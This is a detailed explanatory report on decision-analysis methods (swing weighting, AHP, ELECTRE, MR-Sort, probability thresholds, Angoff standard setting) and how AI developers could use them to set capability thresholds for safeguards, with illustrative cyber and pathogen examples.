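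In *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, Pape (2020) used fixed reference points for the swings. He asked how much a company would gain by improving its decisions in one area from average to the top 10%. Paying staff correctly is vital to any company, but most Western companies already do it well enough, so Pape would expect a small swing there. Fixed reference points would also suit capability thresholds, because a developer could add a candidate later without asking for all the weights again.

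### The weighted sum

The additive model multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

*V*(*a*) = *w*<sub>1</sub> × *v*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × *v*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub> × *v*<sub>*n*</sub>(*a*)

Here *V*(*a*) is the total for option *a*, *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) is its score on criterion *i*, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of that criterion, and the weights sum to 1. The total for the factor-of-two threshold is 0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 54.5. The other two thresholds total 50 each.

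Sensitivity analysis tests how easily the winner changes. If the panel varies the weight on warning time and keeps the other two weights in proportion, a factor of two wins only while that weight is between about 0.47 and 0.58. Above this range a factor of 1.5 wins, and below it a factor of five wins. The result also depends on the value function. If the panel had used a straight line for warning time, seven months would have scored 58 instead of 75, and a factor of two would have come last with 46. The panel's preference for a factor of two is therefore narrow, and the panel has good reason to think harder about warning time.

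According to the manual, the results of models with many criteria often change remarkably little when the weights change, partly because options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on related ones. The three criteria here conflict, as safety and early access to AI often do, so it would be unwise to assume that the choice of threshold will be similarly insensitive to the weights.

A panel that cannot agree on exact weights can use ranges. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) did this when comparing responses to an invasive crayfish found in Sweden. It adapted swing weighting to produce upper and lower bounds on the weights, and put bounds on the probabilities too. Some drastic measures, such as draining the water and dredging, came out as bad choices across the whole range, so they could be ruled out without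 settling every disagreement.

Another weakness of the table is that it treats estimates as certain. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to give 12 months of warning or none. The average is six months, which scores about 67 on the panel's value function, but the average of the two possible scores is only 50. Keeney and Raiffa's full method accounts for this uncertainty. It attaches a probability to each outcome and replaces values with utilities, which also reflect how much the decision-maker dislikes risk. In principle it suits catastrophic risks better, but it takes more work and usually needs a specialist.

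### When is it legitimate to add?

Adding scores across criteria makes sense only if the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning that the rate at which the panel would trade one criterion for another doesn't depend on the level of a third. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for the words "it depends". If someone can't judge an option on one criterion without knowing how it does on another, the condition probably doesn't hold.

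It fails easily for AI safeguards. Suppose a developer compares packages of safeguards on three criteria: how often attackers can trick the model past its filters, how likely thieves are to steal the model, and cost. Anyone who steals the model can remove the filters, so an attacker can get unrestricted help by either route. Assume the two routes succeed or fail independently. If theft is impossible, filters that cut the success rate of tricks from 50% to 10% reduce the attacker's overall chance of success by 40 percentage points. If theft succeeds 90% of the time, the same filters reduce it only from 95% to 91%. How much the developer should pay for the filters therefore depends on how secure the model is against theft, so no fixed weight on filters can be right in both cases.

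The simplest remedy is to merge the two criteria into one, such as the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted help by any route. Otherwise the panel needs a more complicated formula. Keeney found in the 1970s that a blood bank's concern about shortages was not independent of its concern about wasted blood. Although this case had only two criteria, most non-specialists would not feel confident working out the resulting formula, according to the manual.

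People can still score criteria wrongly when the criteria pass the test. Smith and Dyer point out that criteria whose values are simply multiplied together pass, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. A correct additive formula therefore exists, but people who score each criterion separately are unlikely to arrive at it. Separate scoring also requires that an improvement on one criterion feels equally large whatever the levels of the others, but in a product the effect of the improvement depends on those levels.

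This matters for AI because expected harm (*N* × *P* × *h*) is a product. Suppose three threats each involve one attempt a year. The first has a 9% chance of killing 1,000 people, the second a 1% chance of killing 9,000, and the third a 4% chance of killing 4,000. Their expected tolls are 90, 90 and 160 deaths a year. If a panel scores probability and death toll on linear scales, from 0 for the lowest of the three values to 100 for the highest, and weights them equally, the first two threats get 50 points each and the third gets 37.5, the lowest score despite the highest expected toll. Risk assessors should multiply first and enter expected harm as a single criterion.

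### Other ways to ask for weights

Several other methods produce weights that also sum to 1 and look just like swing weights, but they ask different questions.

| Method | What it asks | What the weight means |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important is warning time, from 0 to 10? | A general attitude, with no stated range |
| Swing weighting | How much is this move from worst to best worth, compared with the most valuable one? | The relative value of the full range |
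| Trade-off questions | How much delay would you accept for this much more warning? | The same, worked out from an even exchange |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | Which of these two criteria is more important, and how strongly, from 1 to 9? | A share of importance, worked out from every pair |
| MACBETH | Is the difference in attractiveness between these two swings very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme? | The value of the full range, worked out from words |
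| Best-worst method | How much more important is the top criterion than each of the others, and each of the others than the bottom one? | A share of importance, worked out from fewer pairs |

Trade-off questions have the clearest meaning because they describe an exchange that someone could make. If the panel would accept 20 weeks of delay in return for about five months of warning, those two changes are worth the same to it. Five months scores nearly 60 on the panel's value function, so the weight on delay must be nearly 0.6 times the weight on warning, which is close to what the panel's answers to the swing questions implied. But such exchanges are hard to judge, especially when one side is a catastrophe.

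In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), devised by Thomas Saaty, people compare criteria in pairs, which they generally find easy. In an example from the manual, someone rates the first criterion as five times as important as the second and nine times as important as the third, and the second as three times as important as the third. To be consistent, the first would have to be 15 times as important as the third, but the scale stops at nine. Software finds the weights that best fit the answers, here about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07. Critics object that nothing justifies turning "strongly more important" into a five, and that people weigh the criteria before anyone has said what range each one covers.

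The most heated dispute is over rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. AHP can also score the options in pairs, and in its original form each option receives a share of a fixed total on each criterion. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and threshold B is four times as good as threshold A on the first but A is three times as good as B on the second. B ranks first, by 0.525 to 0.475. Adding threshold C, which is identical to B, reduces B's share of the points more than A's. A then ranks first, by 0.356 to 0.322, although nothing about A or B has changed.

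Saaty replied that such reversals can be reasonable, because an option may lose some of its appeal when it stops being rare. That could be true of goods such as hats or paintings, but it is hard to see why a safety threshold should become worse because a committee has considered a duplicate. AHP's defenders also offer a version that compares each option with the best one on each criterion, instead of dividing up a fixed total, and this keeps B ahead in the example. Swing weighting has a milder form of the same problem. If a new option extends the range of a criterion and the analyst stretches the scale to fit, the old weights no longer apply. The manual advises keeping the original scale and giving the new option a score below 0 or above 100.

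MACBETH keeps the convenience of verbal answers but asks about differences in attractiveness, so its weights can mean the same thing as swing weights. Its software flags contradictory answers and helps people correct them. However, several sets of numbers may fit the same words, which makes a particular weight harder to explain to outsiders. The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015, mainly saves effort by requiring fewer comparisons (13 for eight criteria, compared with 28 for AHP). Like AHP, it usually asks about importance in general, though an analyst could ask about swings instead.

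Swing weights and trade-off questions seem the best choice for a public justification because they produce statements a critic can dispute, such as that 12 months of warning are worth more than avoiding 20 weeks of delay. A weight of 0.5 for safety is much harder to dispute usefully. Whether people take proper account of each criterion's range when they answer is an empirical question.

### When a good score hides a terrible one

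In an additive model, a good score on one criterion can make up for a terrible score on another. Decision analysts call this compensation. The manual gives the example of a fictional family choosing a toaster. The winning toaster gets the lowest score, 0, on drawbacks, and the consumer magazine that tested it didn't recommend it because it had too many. It still wins because it is cheap, toasts evenly and takes thick bread.

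Letting a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another is sensible for everyday purchases. But if the panel on AI research lowered its weight on warning time from 0.5 to 0.45, a factor of five would win with 55 points, even though it gives no warning. Many people would say that no amount of convenience could make up for having no warning.

One remedy is to set limits before scoring. The panel could reject any threshold that gives less than three months of warning, which would eliminate the factor of five, and then compare the others as before. Limits are easy to explain and check, but a threshold that misses one slightly is rejected however good it is otherwise. The manual warns that limits can introduce bias if people choose them after seeing how the options score.

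Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also makes it harder to offset a very low one, because a zero on any criterion makes the total zero. On the panel's present scales, zero marks the worst of the three factors on each criterion. The factors of 1.5 and five would both get a total of zero, since each is the worst on at least one criterion. To multiply the scores, the panel would have to redefine zero on each scale as a level so bad that nothing could make up for it.

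Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy and colleagues began to develop in France in the 1960s, compare options in pairs instead of giving each one an overall score. In ELECTRE I, one option outranks another if it does at least as well on criteria that carry enough of the total weight and is not too much worse on any single criterion. The weights work more like votes than like rates at which a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another.

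Suppose that, to outrank another option, an option must do at least as well on criteria with at least half the total weight and trail by less than 30 points on every other criterion. A factor of two then outranks 1.5, because it does better on delay and agreement, which together have half the weight, and trails by only 25 points on warning. A factor of five neither outranks the others nor is outranked by them, because the shortfalls are too large in both directions. This is arguably a fair reflection of the scores, but it leaves the panel without a decision. The result also depends on the cut-offs. If the panel allowed shortfalls of up to 50 points, 1.5 and two would outrank each other.

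For AI thresholds, it is probably easiest to publicly defend ruling out options that exceed a limit on unacceptable outcomes, then comparing the rest by adding up their scores across the criteria. But someone still has to justify the limit. A limit on catastrophic harm is a risk tolerance, and hardly any developer has explained theirs.

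## How can a method for ranking options produce a threshold?

A threshold is used to decide whether a single model, often one that nobody has built yet, needs stronger safeguards. A ranking only compares options, so it can show that one model is more dangerous than another but not whether either needs those safeguards. A panel can get from comparisons to a threshold in three ways. It can rank candidate thresholds and adopt the highest-ranked one, sort models directly into tiers, or work out how probable the danger must be for the benefits of safeguards to outweigh their drawbacks.

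### Ranking the thresholds themselves

The panel on AI research treated thresholds as options when it compared factors of 1.5, two and five. A fuller example concerns cyberattacks, and all its numbers are illustrative. A developer has settled on a package of safeguards that includes stricter filters and identity checks for users who want advanced security tools. It now has to choose the level of ability that triggers the package:

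- **A (early):** the model helps novices attack poorly defended systems through known flaws.
- **B (middle):** the model automates a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.
- **C (late):** the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

B and C resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Swing points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
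| Harm prevented | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Beneficial use kept | 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Agreement between evaluators | 0 | 100 | 60 | 25 | 0.125 |
| Time to install safeguards | 100 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 0.075 |
| **Weighted total** | **57.5** | **69.25** | **37.5** | | |

Threshold A prevents the most harm but also restricts many harmless models. Evaluators agree least about A, because it is hard to tell how much the model contributed to a novice's success. They agree most about B, because they can watch a model attack a practice network. For C, they can disagree about how many systems count as "many". The swing points mean that the panel values the full improvement in beneficial use, from A's level to C's, 60% as much as the full improvement in harm prevented.

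The total for B is 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.125 × 100 + 0.075 × 50 = 69.25. If the panel changes the weight on harm prevented and keeps the other weights in proportion to each other, B stays best as long as that weight is between about 0.085 and 0.64. Two people can therefore both support B even if one would give harm prevented a fifth of the weight and the other three fifths. The exact weights matter much less here than they did for the AI research threshold.

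B's lead depends more on a factual estimate. Its score of 70 means it provides 70% of the extra protection that A offers over C. If cyber experts lowered that figure below 46.5%, A would rank first, so the panel would do better to examine this estimate than to keep arguing about the weights. The panel should also check for double counting, since time to install safeguards may matter only because it prevents harm. Without that criterion, B still leads with about 71 points, against 54 for A and 41 for C.

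B is only the best of the three thresholds compared, and one worded somewhere between A and B might beat it. If that threshold's scores all lay halfway between those of A and B, it would total about 63, less than B. But intermediate wording need not have intermediate effects. If the experts scored it 95 on harm prevented, 40 on beneficial use, 60 on agreement and 80 on time, it would total 73 and win. After a first round, the panel should therefore look on either side of the winner for a threshold that gives up a little on one criterion and gains a lot on another.

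This approach suits a company that is drafting its policy. The panel makes the choice once, and the same wording applies to all later models. Somebody still has to decide whether each model has crossed the threshold.

### Sorting models into tiers

Sorting methods assign each model to a tier without comparing it with other models. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) divides them into two families. The first gives each model an overall score and cuts the scale at fixed points, so a good result on one criterion can offset a terrible one on another. The second compares each model with a boundary profile, which lists one result for each criterion and marks the border between two tiers. ELECTRE Tri, an outranking method from 1992, belongs to the second family, as does a simpler version of it called MR-Sort ("majority rule sorting").

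Suppose a developer has two tiers, one with ordinary safeguards and one with strict safeguards. These methods set conditions for entering the better class, so "better" must mean safer, and the better class is the tier with ordinary safeguards. A model qualifies for that tier if it stays within the boundary on criteria that together carry a required majority of the weight, here 0.6.

| Criterion | Weight | Boundary for ordinary safeguards | Override | Model X | Model Y |
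|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-writing tasks solved | 0.40 | At most 40% | Above 80% | 35% | 85% |
| Practice networks taken over | 0.35 | At most 30% | Above 70% | 45% | 20% |
| Increase in novices' success | 0.25 | At most 1.5 times | Above 3 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

Model X exceeds the boundary on practice networks but stays within it on the other two criteria, which carry 0.65 of the weight, so it gets ordinary safeguards. Model Y stays within the boundary on criteria worth exactly 0.6, which would normally be enough. However, it solves 85% of the exploit-writing tasks, a result extreme enough to put it in the strict tier regardless of its other results. Decision analysts call this kind of override a veto. Basic MR-Sort has no veto, but some versions add one, and a safety policy should probably include one.

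MR-Sort is crude near the boundary. A model that solves 41% of the exploit tasks counts as over the boundary, just like one that solves 79%. ELECTRE Tri makes the change gradual. It might give full credit to a result up to two points over the boundary and none to a result ten points over. A model six points over would then get half credit. Objections also build up gradually before they become a veto. The method combines the credits and objections into one index, which must reach a required level, usually between 0.5 and 1.

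This refinement adds many numbers that somebody has to justify. With five criteria and three tiers, ELECTRE Tri needs at least 31 numbers, while MR-Sort without vetoes needs 16. Ersek Uyanık knew of no rigorous way to obtain ELECTRE Tri's numbers by questioning a decision-maker. MR-Sort seems the better choice for a public policy, since anyone with the test results could check the classification by hand.

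Even so, weights cannot express every sensible rule. Suppose an attack on a network has two stages. The attacker must first find a flaw and write an exploit to break in, then move through the network and avoid detection. A panel might accept ordinary safeguards for a model that is weak at both parts of at least one stage, but refuse them for a model that is weak at only one part of each stage, because a human accomplice could fill the gaps.

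No set of weights reproduces this rule. The two criteria in each stage must together reach the required majority, so the combined weight of all four must be at least twice the majority. But any pair with one criterion from each stage must fall short of the majority. Two such pairs also cover all four criteria, so their combined weight would also have to be less than twice the majority, which is a contradiction.

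The panel could list the acceptable combinations instead of using weights. But there are 168 possible lists for four criteria and more than 2.4 trillion for seven, so this works only when there are few criteria or when most combinations are obviously acceptable or unacceptable.

### Inferring boundaries from cases

Most people would struggle to say what the required majority should be. Ersek Uyanık considers it bad practice to ask them for such numbers directly and recommends asking them to classify cases instead. An expert who cannot assign a weight to exploit writing may still have a clear view of whether a particular model needs strict safeguards.

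When a single criterion decides the tier, the threshold is simple to infer. Suppose experts have put models that solved 20% and 35% of the exploit tasks in the ordinary tier, and models that solved 60% and 80% in the strict tier. The boundary then lies between 35% and 60%. Asking the experts to classify an imaginary model near the middle of that range roughly halves it, and four such questions narrow it to less than two percentage points.

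With several criteria, a computer searches for the weights, required majority and boundaries that best reproduce the experts' classifications. *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (2021) describes this approach, which researchers have used to predict the ASA score, a standard rating of a patient's health before surgery.

Often many rules fit the same cases. An analyst can pick one of them or, more cautiously, apply them all. In the example, a model that solves 30% of the tasks belongs in the ordinary tier under every rule that fits, while a model that solves 50% could belong in either tier. The analyst can ask the experts to decide on the second model, since their earlier decisions do not settle it. Sometimes no rule fits. If the experts gave ordinary safeguards to one model and strict safeguards to another that was less capable on every criterion, they either made a mistake or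 used a criterion that is not on the list.

Frontier AI offers few cases to learn from. OpenAI had rated no model above High before Astra, so it would have had only one example past its Critical boundary. A panel would have to classify mostly hypothetical models, and its members might judge these differently from real ones that a company wants to release. Inferred boundaries also reproduce past errors. If developers have been too lenient, the software will produce a precise boundary that is also too lenient.

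### Dangerous pathogens

The United States keeps a list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health. Laboratories that hold them must follow rules on security, transfers and staff training. The government reviews the list at least every two years to decide which pathogens are dangerous enough to justify the restrictions. This review is probably the closest existing parallel to sorting AI models by danger.

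In *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022) tested whether MCDA could support the review. Their study was exploratory and did not set the list. They scored 73 pathogens from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria, such as fatality rate, ease of production and availability of treatments. Thirteen experts ranked the criteria by importance but disagreed about the order, so the team put the criteria into three groups weighted 3:2:1. These weights reflected judgements of general importance and were not swing weights.

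The team calculated two totals for each pathogen, one for how feasible an attack would be and one for its consequences. A pathogen had to reach a cut-off on both, so terrible consequences could not make up for a nearly impossible attack. The scores had no natural gap where the team could place the cut-offs, so any choice would separate some pathogens with similar scores.

To choose defensible cut-offs, the team invented four pathogens that plainly did not belong on the list, including one that was easy to grow and spread but did not infect humans. The team then generated thousands of sets of weights and looked for cut-offs that excluded all four pathogens under nearly every set without shrinking the dangerous region more than necessary. It settled on 0.36 for one total and 0.56 for the other, out of a maximum of 1. These cut-offs excluded the invented pathogens with 97% of the weight sets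 under one grouping of the criteria and 96% under another.

Most real pathogens then fell clearly on one side. Under the first grouping, 20 were in the dangerous region with every set of weights, six more were in it with over 45% of the sets, and only two others ever entered it. The results for a few pathogens depended heavily on the grouping. The original SARS virus was in the dangerous region with about 60% of the weight sets under one grouping and 7% under the other. H5N1 bird flu was never in it under the first grouping but was with 67% of the sets under the second.

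AI developers could also use invented cases. A company could describe several models that obviously need no special safeguards and several that obviously do, then reject any rule that misclassifies them. People who disagree about how to weight the criteria may still agree on these cases.

Pillai and colleagues also tried a logic tree, in which a low score on any one of nine criteria rules out a pathogen. The override for AI models works in the opposite direction, since one alarming result is enough to require strict safeguards. Ruling out a threat on one low score makes sense when an attack needs every ingredient and nobody can supply the missing one. It is riskier for AI, because an attacker can often make up for a model's weakness with another tool or a skilled accomplice.

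Both methods excluded the same eight listed pathogens, and officials had already proposed removing seven of them. This overlap is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the official programme chose the experts who reviewed the scores. The eighth was *Clostridium botulinum*, which the government places in its most dangerous tier because it produces the highly lethal botulinum toxin. Pillai and colleagues saw little justification for keeping it there, because its spores are everywhere and infections are rare. A critic could reply that criteria suited to infectious diseases don't capture the danger of a poison. When a formula contradicts an established judgement, either could be wrong, so someone has to examine the reasons.

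The scoring also left out the harm that restricting a pathogen can do. Its cut-offs separate more plausible weapons from less plausible ones, but they do not show that the restrictions are worth the research they hinder. The logic tree partly accounted for such harm because its first step was to consider how regulation would affect public health, which kept the virus that causes COVID-19 off the list during the pandemic. Setting an AI threshold would require weighing these harms more fully.

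### How probable must the danger be?

Sorting works well when a developer knows how a model performs on each criterion. Often the developer knows only that the model might be dangerous, and it can instead use the rule that weighs the consequences of acting too late against those of acting too early.

The rule comes from comparing expected losses. If *p* is the probability of danger, leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of *p* × *C*<sub>late</sub>, where *C*<sub>late</sub> is the loss from a miss. Applying them has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>early</sub>, where *C*<sub>early</sub> is the loss from a false alarm. The two are equal at *p*\* = *C*<sub>early</sub> / (*C*<sub>early</sub> + *C*<sub>late</sub>), which is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

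Doctors face the same problem when they consider treating a patient who may not have the disease, except that they can also order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only in between, where the result could change the decision. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, give the example of an exercise test where an abnormal result would put the probability of disease at 98% and a normal result would put it at 76%. Many doctors would skip the test because they would reach the same diagnosis either way.

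An AI developer can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop waiting for evidence. Suppose *p*\* is 10% and a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 20% of harmless ones. If the developer initially puts the probability of danger at 5%, a flag raises it to about 17% and a clean result lowers it to about 1%, so the developer should apply the safeguards only if the test flags the model. If the initial probability is 50%, even a clean result leaves it at 20%, and the developer should apply the safeguards without waiting. If the test is free and immediate, it is useful only when the initial probability is between about 3% and 31%. A slow or expensive test is useful over a narrower range.

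Read literally, a "cannot rule out" rule requires safeguards whenever *p* is above zero. No test can reduce the probability to exactly zero, so every model would need safeguards. That would make sense only if false alarms did no harm. In practice a company must have some small probability *p*\* in mind at which it would consider the danger ruled out. Rearranging the formula gives (1 − *p*\*)/*p*\*, which is how many times worse than a false alarm this probability implies a miss is. The probabilities in the table are possible readings of each phrase, not figures from any policy.

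| Rule in words | Possible *p*\* | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule it out", read strictly | 1% | 99 times a false alarm |
| "We cannot rule it out", read loosely | 10% | Nine times a false alarm |
| "It is more likely than not" | 50% | The same as a false alarm |
| "We have shown that it is dangerous" | 90% | A ninth of a false alarm |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the phrase "cannot rule out" or something close to it. Outsiders could reasonably ask them what probability would count as ruling the danger out, because the value placed on a miss differs by a factor of 11 between the first two rows. They could also ask a company that waits for proof why it considers a needless restriction nine times as bad as a missed danger. That ratio would be very hard to defend for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

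A miss should be measured by the harm that the safeguards would prevent, on average, if the model really were dangerous. The harm from a successful attack is the wrong measure, because a dangerous model may never reach anyone who is willing and able to misuse it. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm with perfect safeguards, but the real safeguards would prevent only half the harm. The ratio falls to 4.5, and *p*\* rises from 10% to 18%. Weaker safeguards thus justify a later trigger, though the sensible response may be to find stronger ones.

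MCDA can help estimate the ratio, because both errors cause several kinds of harm. Swing weighting could put deaths, delayed medicines and lost business on one scale, but it cannot supply *p*, which is a factual judgement. The formula also treats a model as either dangerous or harmless, so a developer who distinguishes several levels of ability would have to apply it to each level separately.

### From a capability level to a test score

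A developer that has chosen a level of ability still needs to know which test result corresponds to it. Examiners face a similar problem when they set pass marks, and one solution is the Angoff method. Judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent and estimate this person's chance of answering each question correctly. The average of these estimates becomes the pass mark. For AI, the candidate would be the least capable model that ought to trigger the safeguards. If experts thought such a model had a 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% chance of solving four tasks, the cut-off would be an average score of 55%.

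In the bookmark method, judges receive the questions in order of difficulty and mark the point at which a borderline candidate would start to get them wrong. They therefore don't have to make a separate estimate for every question.

Neither method discovers an existing correct pass mark. According to *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), Gregory Cizek saw standard setting as correctly following a rational procedure, laid down in advance, that produces a number. On this view, a pass mark, like a court's verdict, is legitimate because the people who reached it followed a fair process. But if two panels follow the same process and reach very different numbers, a candidate can reasonably object that the result depended on who was on the panel.

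Medical schools set considerably different pass marks for the same questions. *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools* (Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues) compared schools that had put shared questions into their final examinations. Across 19 schools in 2013/14, the highest pass mark was 14.5 percentage points above the lowest. Across 26 schools the following year, the gap was 25 points. A few unusual schools account for much of the gap, since the middle half of schools lay within 5.7 points of each other in the first year and 6.5 in the second. Still, representatives of the schools had suggested that even a four-point gap between the strictest and most lenient school would matter educationally.

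Schools that were strict in one year tended to be strict in the next (correlation 0.57), so the differences were not just chance. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018) found that nine schools judging the same 49 questions set pass marks from 50% to 60%. These schools used different methods, and those that used Angoff applied it differently, which may explain part of the gap.

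Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025), in *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, removed most of those differences. They divided 12 teachers at a Malaysian dental school into two panels with similar experience and specialisms, gave them the same training and had them follow the same steps. Both panels saw feedback on their estimates and discussed them before the final round. On 20 multiple-choice questions, the Angoff method produced a median pass mark of 49.75% in one panel and 66.12% in the other, so whether a student with 60% passed would have depended on the panel.

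On short-answer questions the same panels set marks of 51.75% and 58%. The difference was not statistically significant, though a comparison between panels of six could easily miss a real one. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier work in which four panels set very similar marks for two medical examinations. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, studied six exercises with three panels each. The choice of panel made little difference in some exercises but accounted for a large part of the error in four. A developer that convenes only one panel therefore cannot know whether another would have agreed with it.

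The difficulty of the judgements is part of the trouble. Ward and colleagues found that judges overestimated borderline students' performance on hard questions and underestimated it on easy ones. According to *Intra standard setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, the US National Academy of Education considered the judgements that Angoff requires "virtually impossible to make". The bookmark method has a similar weakness. *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* reports that pass marks changed substantially with the difficulty of the questions in the judges' booklets, although the standard should have stayed the same. A panel setting an AI threshold might likewise choose a different level of ability without meaning to if it worked from a harder set of tasks.

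Panels on AI would probably find the task even harder, because few people have studied a model that is only just able to attack a well-defended network, and the tests change almost as fast as the models. Teachers, by contrast, have met many borderline students and can look up how earlier classes answered a question. Before adopting a cut-off, a developer could give the same material to two separate panels and publish both results. If the results differed by 16 points, as the Malaysian panels' did, presenting either number as precise would be misleading, and a developer worried mainly about acting too late would have reason to use the lower one.

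## How much do weights depend on how they are asked for?

The weights people give depend partly on what they want and partly on how an analyst words the questions, groups the criteria and chooses the options, so a single panel can contradict itself. Researchers have no independent record of a person's true weights to compare the answers with. They therefore look for inconsistency, usually by asking for the same weights in two ways and checking whether both answers could be right.

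An inconsistency in the weights matters more when the decision is close. In the cyber example, threshold B (a model that automates a whole attack) wins as long as harm prevented has between 0.085 and 0.64 of the weight. In the AI research example, a factor of two wins only if warning time has between about 0.47 and 0.58 of the weight, so a small bias could easily change the choice there without changing it in the cyber example.

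### Splitting a criterion into parts

A criterion tends to gain weight when an analyst divides it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives spelled out in anything from three to six criteria. Objectives spelled out in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that people think of a criterion more readily when they see its parts listed.

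Suppose the cyber panel splits "harm prevented" into deaths, financial losses and disrupted public services. If each threshold scores the same on all three parts as it did on harm as a whole, the decision hasn't changed, and the parts should share the original 100 swing points. But a panel that considers them one at a time might give each part 70 points, because each seems a little more important than beneficial use, which has 60. Harm then has 210 of the 310 points, which raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.68. A now beats B by 72.6 to 69.5, so the safeguards start earlier only because the panel listed harm as three criteria instead of one.

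*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* offers another explanation, which is that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the criteria and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another. A panel member who ranks deaths above beneficial use will give deaths more points, but may not lower that number enough when the criterion covers only a third of the original harm. The same experiment found that dividing a criterion can also lower its weight.

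Weighting in steps can change how much weight each criterion gets. The panel first weights broad branches, such as safety and cost, and then divides each branch's weight among its criteria. Suppose there are two branches, one with two criteria and the other with five, and all seven criteria matter equally. Each criterion should get a seventh of the weight, so the larger branch needs 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. If the panel gives the branches equal weight, each criterion in the smaller branch gets 0.25 and each in the larger branch gets 0.10. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, call this the asymmetry bias.

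They found signs of it in real decisions about the environment and energy. They examined 103 sets of weights from 23 applications with uneven branches. In 71% of the sets, the criteria in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. They looked more closely at 65 of the sets and found 20 in which the top criterion belonged to a branch that did not have the highest weight. In 17 of those 20, the top criterion's branch was the smallest.

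Nearly a third of the 103 sets had roughly the pattern that would result from giving the two branches equal totals. That is hard to explain by preferences alone, though some participants may really have cared most about the criteria in small branches. A long list of harms therefore tends to raise the total weight on harm when a panel weights everything in one list, but to lower the weight on each harm when the panel works through branches.

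### When an option drops out

A swing weight has to shrink when the gap between the best and worst options on a criterion shrinks. Suppose the developer drops threshold C because regulators would never accept such a late trigger. On harm prevented, A scored 100 and B scored 70, so 30% of the gap remains and the weight should fall from 100 points to 30. On beneficial use, 60% of the gap remains, so the weight falls from 60 points to 36. Agreement between evaluators keeps its 25 points, and time to install safeguards falls from 15 to 7.5. If the analyst rescales each criterion so that the better option scores 100 and the worse one scores 0, B wins by 61.9 to 38.1. A panel that keeps the old points of 100, 60, 25 and 15 would choose A, by 57.5 to 42.5.

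People tend to keep their old weights when the ranges change, or to adjust them too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people adjusted too little with both methods tested. They also devised an index that is 1 when people change their weights as much as they should and 0 when they don't change them at all. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34.

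The method of asking makes a large difference to the weights. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. Fischer attributes the difference to people noticing the range more when a question makes them compare one gain with another.

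The table applies these results to the choice between A and B to give a rough sense of scale. It uses the simplifying assumption that the index equals the share of the required change in swing points that the panel makes.

| Share of the required change | Where an experiment found a similar figure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | **57.5** | 42.5 |
| 12% | Direct rating (Fischer) | **56.3** | 43.7 |
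| 34% | Average result (von Nitzsch and Weber) | **53.6** | 46.4 |
| 62% | Swing weighting (Fischer) | 48.8 | **51.2** |
| 78% | Best result for trade-off questions (Fischer) | 45.1 | **54.9** |
| All of it | | 38.1 | **61.9** |

The panel has to make at least 56% of the change to reach the right answer. It barely does so with swing weighting and falls far short with direct rating.

Even swing weighting can fail in a more extreme case, where a heavily weighted criterion barely differs between the options. Monat describes a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 when choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is the best on everything else. If the buyer doesn't adjust the weight for the small range in price, the cheapest car wins by 7.0 to 3.0. With the adjustment that Fischer measured for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins, by about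 5.1 to 4.9. Monat set up the example to produce this mistake, but an AI panel could face a similar situation, because safety will usually have a heavy weight and the shortlisted thresholds may offer nearly the same protection.

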